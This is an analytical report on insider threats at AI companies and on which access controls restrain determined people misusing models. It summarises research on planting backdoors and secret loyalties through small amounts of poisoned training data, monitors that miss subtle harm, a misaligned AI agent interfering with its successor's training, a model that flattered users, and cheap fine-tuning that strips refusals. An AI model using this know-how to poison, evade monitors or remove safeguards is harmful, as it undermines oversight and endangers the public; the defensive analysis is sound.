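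Colleagues often notice worrying behaviour before an insider attacks. About 80 per cent of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had caused concern at work, for example by arguing with colleagues or missing shifts. The study had no comparison group, though, and plenty of harmless employees argue and turn up late. Staff may also hesitate to report a friend they expect the company to punish. They are likely to report more if a report usually leads to help with money, health or workload, and only rarely to an investigation.

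Limits on access reduce the damage any one person can do, whether or not anyone suspects him. Each employee gets only the files and systems that his work requires. Managers have to review these permissions regularly, because insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Managers also have to withdraw access as soon as somebody leaves, since 59 per cent of the saboteurs in the 2005 study were former employees or contractors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on filters for training data among several teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this would slow the work and leave a few senior researchers with even more power.

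For the most sensitive actions, such as releasing a model or changing its training data, a company can require a second person's approval. If one employee in 5,000 is malicious and the company chooses approvers at random, a malicious employee has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a malicious approver. An inattentive approver is a bigger risk. One who overlooks three harmful changes in ten gives a saboteur a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt, though each failure could expose him. The system also has to enforce the rule, or an impatient or malicious employee will bypass it.

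Logs record who opened, copied or changed something. They help investigators identify the person responsible and work out which models the company can still trust, but they don't prevent the act. An administrator who can edit the logs can hide what he did, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite. Somebody also has to read the logs. Companies often resist these measures because they slow everyone's work, and Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making them easier to use.

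### The anthrax letters

The worst known attack attributed to a cleared scientist shows how screening can fail. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

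Ivins had worked at the laboratory since 1980 and held a security clearance. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records for the court that had supervised the investigation. They concluded that his history should have disqualified him from the clearance, and that the Army could have learned this by following up on information he had already disclosed. If the FBI was right about him, the government failed to act on a warning it already had.

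The laboratory's access records also showed that Ivins had worked unusually long hours alone at night shortly before the mailings. He said he had gone there to escape trouble at home. Investigators recognised the pattern only after the attack, while looking for a suspect. A rule against working alone with dangerous organisms might have done more to prevent the attack than another interview, because it would not have depended on anyone judging his character correctly.

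Ivins also passed a polygraph test during the investigation, though examiners who reviewed the results years later thought he had cheated. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. Setting it to protect the innocent would reduce that number to 39, but eight of the spies would pass. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to screen federal agency staff. American law also bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

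The anthrax case is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Somebody has to carry anthrax spores out of a laboratory, while an engineer may be able to copy a file without leaving his desk. But software can record almost everything he does on a company computer, which gives an AI company better evidence than the Army had about Ivins.

### Known cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding's case is the clearest, because a jury has heard the evidence. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Prosecutors showed that he had ties to two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 the jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

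Ding started copying files about three years after Google hired him, which fits the research on when motives form. Google began investigating in December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files. A colleague had used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to much of what he took, so Google's best chance of catching him was to notice how much he was copying and where it was going.

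ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project. It denied that this had affected its commercial products or large language models, and said reports of thousands of affected chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The public account comes mainly from the company, which had good reason to play down the damage and has not explained in detail how it discovered the interference. Even by that account, an intern had enough access to disrupt other people's work.

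On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It said someone had bypassed its review process for such changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

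xAI did not name the person or explain the motive, and a company may prefer to blame one employee for an embarrassing product. Users noticed this change within hours because Grok repeated the same subject in public. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that affected only a few people or made the answers slightly less accurate. Changing the prompt is also easier to undo than changing the weights, since staff can simply restore the old text.

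The most recent case involves alleged spying. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 9 October the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI staff had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. According to the complaint, security cameras showed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter.

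Search records are also part of the case. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the engineer allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and executives' locations. OpenAI security allegedly found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had used its own models to help identify the person responsible, and that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

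The engineer has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or sabotage. They told the court that his computer held dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September, many of them containing discussion of possible trade secrets, according to *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). His lawyer replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to an online storage service.

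The judge who ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond in November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors asked another judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. A conviction on the present charge may not establish why he made the recordings.

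Physical security seems to have worked better than screening in this case, since OpenAI found the recorder within days. But if the recordings go back to the start of September, somebody had been listening to the company's meetings for weeks. The Google theft took much longer to discover, with about 19 months between the first copied files and the investigation. These few cases, like the known cases of outsiders, probably overrepresent people who left obvious traces.

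### Backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity*, the report by Banerjee and Aarne, covers insiders who would try to leave no such traces. It considers four kinds of attacker who might secretly change a model, including states, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. States are the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skill and a strategic reason. Terrorist groups might try but are less likely to succeed. A misaligned AI agent might interfere with the training of its successor.

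Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. The threat of prison deters some of them, but those who act know where monitoring is weak. An insider may have a personal grievance or an ideological aim, or may work for a foreign state, in which case he is no longer a lone attacker.

A corrupted model might favour one political view everywhere, which evaluators can detect by asking it enough political questions. Backdoors are already feasible and are harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a type of customer. The most serious possibility is a secret loyalty, where a model works towards an attacker's aims in many situations and adapts its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne thought models did not yet have the abilities this requires but might gain them soon.

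Insiders have an advantage in planting either one. An outsider can put corrupted text on the internet, but can't be sure that a company will collect it or that it will survive the filters. The examples that companies use in the later stages of training are mostly private, and companies probably check them less carefully. An insider can see both the examples and the filters.

The report recommends four defences, none of which depends on identifying the malicious person first.

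| Defence | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Limits who can change weights and data, requires joint approval, and checks that the model in use matches the approved one | The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare |
| Data auditing | Filters the training data and records where it came from | Small amounts of corrupted data may be enough, and some look harmless |
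| Model auditing | Tests the model's behaviour and examines its weights | Behavioural tests may never include the trigger |
| AI control | Monitors the model in use and limits what it can do | The methods are immature, and monitors may miss subtle harm |

Data auditing could catch almost all corrupted text and still miss enough to plant a backdoor. In an Anthropic experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 corrupted documents, or about 287,500 tokens (words or parts of words), were enough to plant a simple one. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of corrupted text, an attacker needs to insert a thousand times as much, or 287.5 million tokens, to get the same amount through. That is still less than three parts per million of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The experiment covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones, and a secret loyalty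 could be much harder to plant than a simple backdoor.

Comparing digital fingerprints would reveal whether someone had swapped an approved model for a corrupted one, since even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. It would not help if someone corrupted the model before the company approved it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to use four defences together, although they consider all of them significantly underdeveloped. They also recommend that American intelligence agencies test companies' security in practice exercises, and that the government fund research and help companies share information about attacks.

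Executives are the hardest insiders to restrain. A chief executive may be able to override a security rule, offer a business reason for an unusual request and influence the investigation afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a sudden advance in AI could tempt an executive to make a powerful model secretly loyal to himself. Background checks on junior engineers would not reduce this risk, and a second approver whose job depends on the executive may not feel free to refuse.

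### The dispute over foreign staff

In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help they could give, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

About a week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but could impose a similar one on another model. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign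 employees from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites.

Supporters of tighter rules can point out that Ding was a Chinese citizen with ties to Chinese companies, and that foreign governments can pressure their citizens through relatives at home. American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Defence contractors and chip makers have worked under this rule for decades.

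However, a ban based on nationality would mostly exclude harmless people. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 5,000 staff are foreign, one of those 2,000 is a malicious insider, and foreign staff are ten times as likely as Americans to be one. The ban would remove 1,999 innocent people along with the insider, and the remaining 3,000 staff would still have about a 14 per cent chance of including another. These numbers are invented and favour the ban, since nobody has shown that foreign staff are ten times as likely to be malicious. Such a ban would not have affected Ivins, who was American.

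A ban on foreign nationals could cause a severe loss of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere, so it overstates how many people a ban would affect. But China is recruiting from the same pool. Researchers who left could take their knowledge to a competitor, and a ban meant to keep American secrets from China might end up helping it catch up.

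Just Security recommends basing the strictness of checks on each person's access. Most employees would need only a basic check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have to answer questions about foreign contacts, travel and business ties. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face continuing checks similar to those for a government clearance. This is much more sensible than a ban because it concentrates on the people who could do the most damage. The strictest checks should apply to Americans in those jobs too, or the company will miss insiders like Ivins.

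Even graded checks could become a pretext for discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A vague question about "foreign influence" could easily count against someone who phones his parents in Shanghai every week. Clear criteria, decisions made by people and a right of appeal would reduce this risk.

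There is disagreement over whether employees should have a right to see the evidence gathered about them. California, where most leading AI companies are based, requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell the applicant, get written permission and provide a copy on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it describes. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee who lost access because of a mistake might never learn enough to correct it.

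### Whistleblowers

The same controls that catch spies can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. If a company logs every document an employee opens, it can easily work out who told a regulator or journalist about a safety problem. Employees who see a colleague investigated may keep their concerns to themselves. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

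A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the ban covers only those staff, and a company could still present retaliation as an ordinary security investigation. This would be harder if someone outside the employee's chain of command reviewed such investigations.

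Companies also have a security reason to protect whistleblowers. An engineer who notices an unexplained change in the training data may be the only person able to stop a saboteur, particularly if the saboteur is his manager. He is unlikely to come forward if the insider-threat team reports to the executive he suspects.

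## Which access controls hold against a determined individual?

No control on AI models reliably stops a patient person who alters an open-weight model at home. The most durable safeguard that researchers have tested in open weights costs less than $100 to undo, and legal limits on computing power apply to projects hundreds of thousands of times larger. Companies have more power over someone who uses a hosted model, but outsiders got into one of Anthropic's restricted models on the day the company announced it. Checks on DNA orders and dangerous materials can still work after every AI control has failed, but they don't stop a purely digital attack.

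### Identity checks and account bans

A company that hosts a model can check who customers are before giving them accounts. Banks call this "know your customer". A basic check requires only an email address or phone number, while a stricter one requires a passport or proof of employment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists these checks, along with misuse monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules, as measures developers can apply to closed models but generally not to open-weight ones.

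Identity checks mainly restrain a person who builds a harmful tool on a hosted model. They may deter him, and if he goes ahead, they help the police identify him. A ban then cuts off his access to the model. Neither measure affects someone who trains his own model or downloads one.

Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse these checks prevent, and the known cases suggest they are easy to get around. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign on stolen API keys, so a check would have identified the keys' innocent owners. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, but the finished system did not need Claude to run.

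AI companies also know less about their customers than banks do. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality. A passport check would have solved that problem, but it would not have stopped someone from using another person's account.

### Review of fine-tuning requests

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. They can read the training examples, refuse harmful ones, test the altered model and keep monitoring it. These controls restrain a malicious developer who wants a closed model's abilities without its refusals.

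A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has to test how the finished model behaves, however harmless the customer's data looks. Casper and colleagues describe reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such data got past the checks. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

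Even then, if the company approves a bad request, it can notice the misuse and switch the altered model off, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. A customer it refuses can use an open-weight model instead, which will usually be several months behind.

### Restricted release and the Mythos Preview incident

A company can also limit a dangerous model to organisations it has vetted. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers approved defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests. Anthropic also restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its hacking-capable model, announced on 7 April 2026. The company gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could fix their software first.

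The restriction on access to Mythos failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source, reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company.

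Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Reuters, 2026). The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access reached its core systems or went beyond that vendor.

The group reportedly chose not to use the model for hacking, but a malicious member would have had the same access. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still monitor the model and cut the group off, whereas it could not have reversed a leak of the weights.

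David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If 3,000 people could use the model and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95 per cent, which supports his view. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but a leak to a few forum users is weak evidence of that.

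Restricted release still reduces the danger, because attackers are so rare that a few thousand vetted employees are unlikely to include one by chance. People who get in without permission went looking for a way in, as a determined attacker would, so that reasoning doesn't cover them. Restricted release therefore works well against people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, and less well against someone willing to build a relationship with a contractor to gain access.

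### Withholding or delaying open weights

If a developer never publishes a model's weights, a person at home can't alter the model unless somebody steals the weights. Publishing them is irreversible, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

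A developer can also release a model in stages, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, suggests starting with monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders, and going further only when the evidence supports it. The company would publish the weights last. Each earlier stage gives it a chance to see how people misuse the model while it can still decide not to publish them.

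Before releasing its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines Lab ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and used fine-tuning to bring out the most dangerous abilities it could. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Such testing has been rare, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

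This standard is reasonable for a single release, but it depends on what other developers have already published. Once one company releases a dangerous model, every other company can truthfully say that a similar model adds little risk. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges part of this problem. It says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether its models would make existing abilities easier to use.

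One cautious developer also cannot stop others from releasing their models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which thinks Beijing is moving towards tiered rules for open models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese releases have continued, although people have predicted a crackdown since early 2025. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking ability reportedly left out open models as of August, according to The Next Web.

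Technical compromises between open and closed release are immature. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues report that existing encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that a model can provide little of it even after someone removes its refusals. This is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models so far, and researchers have tested it against an attacker who tries to train the model on the missing material.

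In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

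The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, while the filtered models substantially resisted the training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question. None of the defences the team tried withstood every attack.

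Reversing pretraining data filtering now takes ten thousand steps, which is a great scientific improvement but would not be expensive for an attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that it would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Many individuals will find it harder to meet those two requirements than to pay for the fine-tuning.

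Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

The filter had a larger effect as the models grew. On one test of predicting mutations, the filtered models' gains from the smallest size to the largest were only 36 per cent of the unfiltered models' gains on viral proteins, but 99 per cent on other proteins. But most of the effect came from a single family of viruses.

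Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, but someone with savings could afford even a hundredfold increase, to between $4,700 and $7,900.

Other results are less favourable. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the *Deep Ignorance* models' apparent resistance came from how their weights were represented, not from missing knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data made little difference to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. They consider it unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

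### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also give a finished model further training intended to make its refusals survive tampering. This would help most against someone who alters an open-weight model, because it is the only safeguard, other than filtering the training data, that stays in the file he downloads. He can switch off a separate filter that comes with the model.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test, because a compliant model is little use to an attacker if it can no longer give competent answers.

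Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering, scoring above 0.74 in its worst case. This result covers refusals by fairly small models, and a high score doesn't mean the answers would enable a real attack. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defence that resists eight of the nine methods still fails.

Developers' own results have been too optimistic. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new defences often reported resistance to thousands of training examples or more, while the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly stated in November that current safeguards typically fail across the range of possible modifications. It recommends that developers assess every version of a model that other people could make, not only the one they publish.

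Casper and colleagues also doubt that the number of steps is the right measure, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A better measure would be the money, time, data and skill an attacker needs. By that measure, tamper resistance might one day stop a novice, but nobody has shown that it can stop a competent programmer.

### Takedowns by model-sharing sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can delete models that break their rules. This is aimed at people who download an uncensored model that someone else has made, but it works less well when thousands of copies exist. Casper and colleagues add that the sites struggle to identify offending models reliably because there are so many and new ones appear constantly.

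Takedowns could have more effect where people find models most easily. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that 43 per cent of the applications it studied mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command, while 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 30 per cent of the applications, largely because Ollama offered it by default.

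Removing a few popular models from Ollama's library might therefore reduce casual use more than deleting hundreds of obscure ones from Hugging Face, though nobody appears to have tested this. Such a removal would barely inconvenience a determined person, who can look elsewhere or make his own copy.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Training a large model from scratch takes so many chips that somebody could notice. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models with potential uses in hacking. Such a rule would restrain a person who trains his own model on rented chips. It would also identify anyone who rents chips to run or modify the largest open-weight models.

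A check on cloud customers would not identify a small malicious job among ordinary ones. The recovery that needed the most computation in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment took less than a day on one chip, and a student's coursework can easily take as long. To tell the two apart, the cloud company would have to inspect what its customer was doing, which many businesses would refuse. A person with a good enough computer at home avoids the check.

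Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

### Legal thresholds for computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Few companies use this much computation to train a model, so regulators can concentrate on those few.

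Somebody who modifies another company's model can also become a provider under the Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggests that this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. If he can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for another general-purpose model.

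An attack by a lone developer can fall far below these limits. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, so it took about 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8), or 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of 10^25.

The table converts these figures into time on the gaming card used in the earlier cost estimates, which does 10^14 useful operations a second. These times don't account for memory limits.

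| Work | Operations | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10^19 | 35 hours |
| Undoing the filter in the largest protein model, upper estimate | 2.4 × 10^19 | 67 hours |
| A third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 11 years |
| A third of gpt-oss-120b's training | 1.6 × 10^24 | 520 years |
| A third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 years |
| The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 years |

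A person who modifies gpt-oss-120b would become a provider only after doing more than 100,000 times as much training as the *Deep Ignorance* attack required, at a cost of about $2 million in rented chips. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because one low enough to cover that attack would also cover anyone who rents a single chip for about ten hours.

These thresholds identify the companies whose models could be most dangerous and make them responsible for what they release. A threshold won't reveal who downloads a model's weights, but it can help against a lone developer indirectly if it makes the company test the model properly before publishing them.

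A new American rule also works indirectly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. It doesn't cover a person fine-tuning a model on his own graphics card, but Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so a chip shortage could delay the models he downloads.

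### DNA orders and dangerous materials

An attack that needs physical materials gives other people a chance to stop it, whichever AI system the attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a shared screening procedure. The group estimates that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

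Screening of orders for genetic material is far from complete. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have questioned. This suggests that many companies' checks were poor, although the buyer in the test belonged to a genuine research organisation, and a lone attacker might not.

AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many harmful proteins redesigned by AI. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Defenders can therefore improve a physical control centrally after finding a flaw, whereas developers cannot update copies of an open-weight model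 that people have already downloaded.

Legal requirements for screening have been weaker than the screening technology. A 2024 U.S. framework applied only to buyers spending federal research money, so a company without such customers could ignore it. A presidential order in May 2025 directed officials to revise it. Universal screening would be better, because a determined buyer will look for the least careful seller.

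Governments also control materials directly. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must register, and the FBI vets the people who handle them. The European Union bars the public from buying certain ingredients for explosives without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

Several imperfect checks can be effective together. If a plan requires five purchases and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report is 83 per cent, although the police still have to recognise what it means. An insider with authorised access to dangerous material may never need to buy anything. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender was an insider of this kind.

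Physical controls are most useful against a person with an altered model at home, the case where AI controls are weakest, but they don't protect against fraud or data theft.

### Can defenders use the time?

When a company restricts a closed model, it delays a lone developer until an open model catches up. For hacking, this delay has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Open models can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

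Some defenders have used the delay to fix vulnerabilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox within weeks of the model's announcement. An attacker who gets a similar model months later can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates.

The release of the open model GLM-5.3 was then a test of whether the time had been enough. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Lambert's earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that even publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk".

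Security researchers then disclosed so many critical flaws that people named the month "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He interprets reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, since people are finding and fixing flaws. His evidence also fits a more worrying explanation, that attackers need longer than a month to turn a new ability into serious harm.

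Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and he says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers that overstated because, according to The Next Web's summary of his objection, a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

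Both views are right, but about different victims. Mozilla can update millions of browsers quickly, but a hospital may run old equipment that staff are afraid to switch off. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A few months' delay therefore helps organisations that can install fixes within days, but does little for those that take a year.

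A delay is most useful when someone has planned how to use it. A company that shares a restricted model only with large technology firms protects those firms' products first. Water companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software may need the help more, but giving each extra organisation access makes another leak more likely.

### Costs to research, privacy and competition

Withholding weights makes safety research harder. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Scientists could not have run most of the tampering experiments above without full access to the weights. Filtering has a drawback too. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much biology rather than too little, which might make a model less useful to somebody working on a vaccine.

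Identity checks would make many harmless people give up their privacy, and thieves would target a company's collection of passport scans. It would be fairer to require strict checks only for the few functions that could do serious damage, such as advanced hacking, and no checks for ordinary conversation.

Restrictions can also protect established companies from competition. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper open models that customers can run themselves. Both companies would gain commercially if governments restricted those models, which is a reason to check their warnings carefully but not to dismiss them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though as a competitor he had a motive to say so.

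Thinking Machines Lab, which has the opposite interest because it publishes open models, warns that a few laboratories could end up with most of the expertise. Restricting access despite that risk is easier to justify for a model that would give strangers a dangerous new ability than for one that only matches what they can already download.

### The four routes and the controls

The table rates each control against a determined individual. "None" means that the control has little or no direct effect on that route.

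| Control | Training from scratch | Altering an open-weight model | Building on a hosted model | Sabotage by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | None | None | Moderate, but weak against stolen or second accounts | None |
| Restricted release | None | None | Strong until someone leaks access | None, because he already has access |
| Review of fine-tuning | None | None | Moderate, if the company also tests the result | None |
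| Withholding weights | None | Strong for that model, until an open one matches it | None | None |
| Filtering training data | None, because he chooses the data | Weak against a skilled person, better against a novice | Moderate, if the model lacks the knowledge | None |
| Tamper resistance | None | Weak | None | None |
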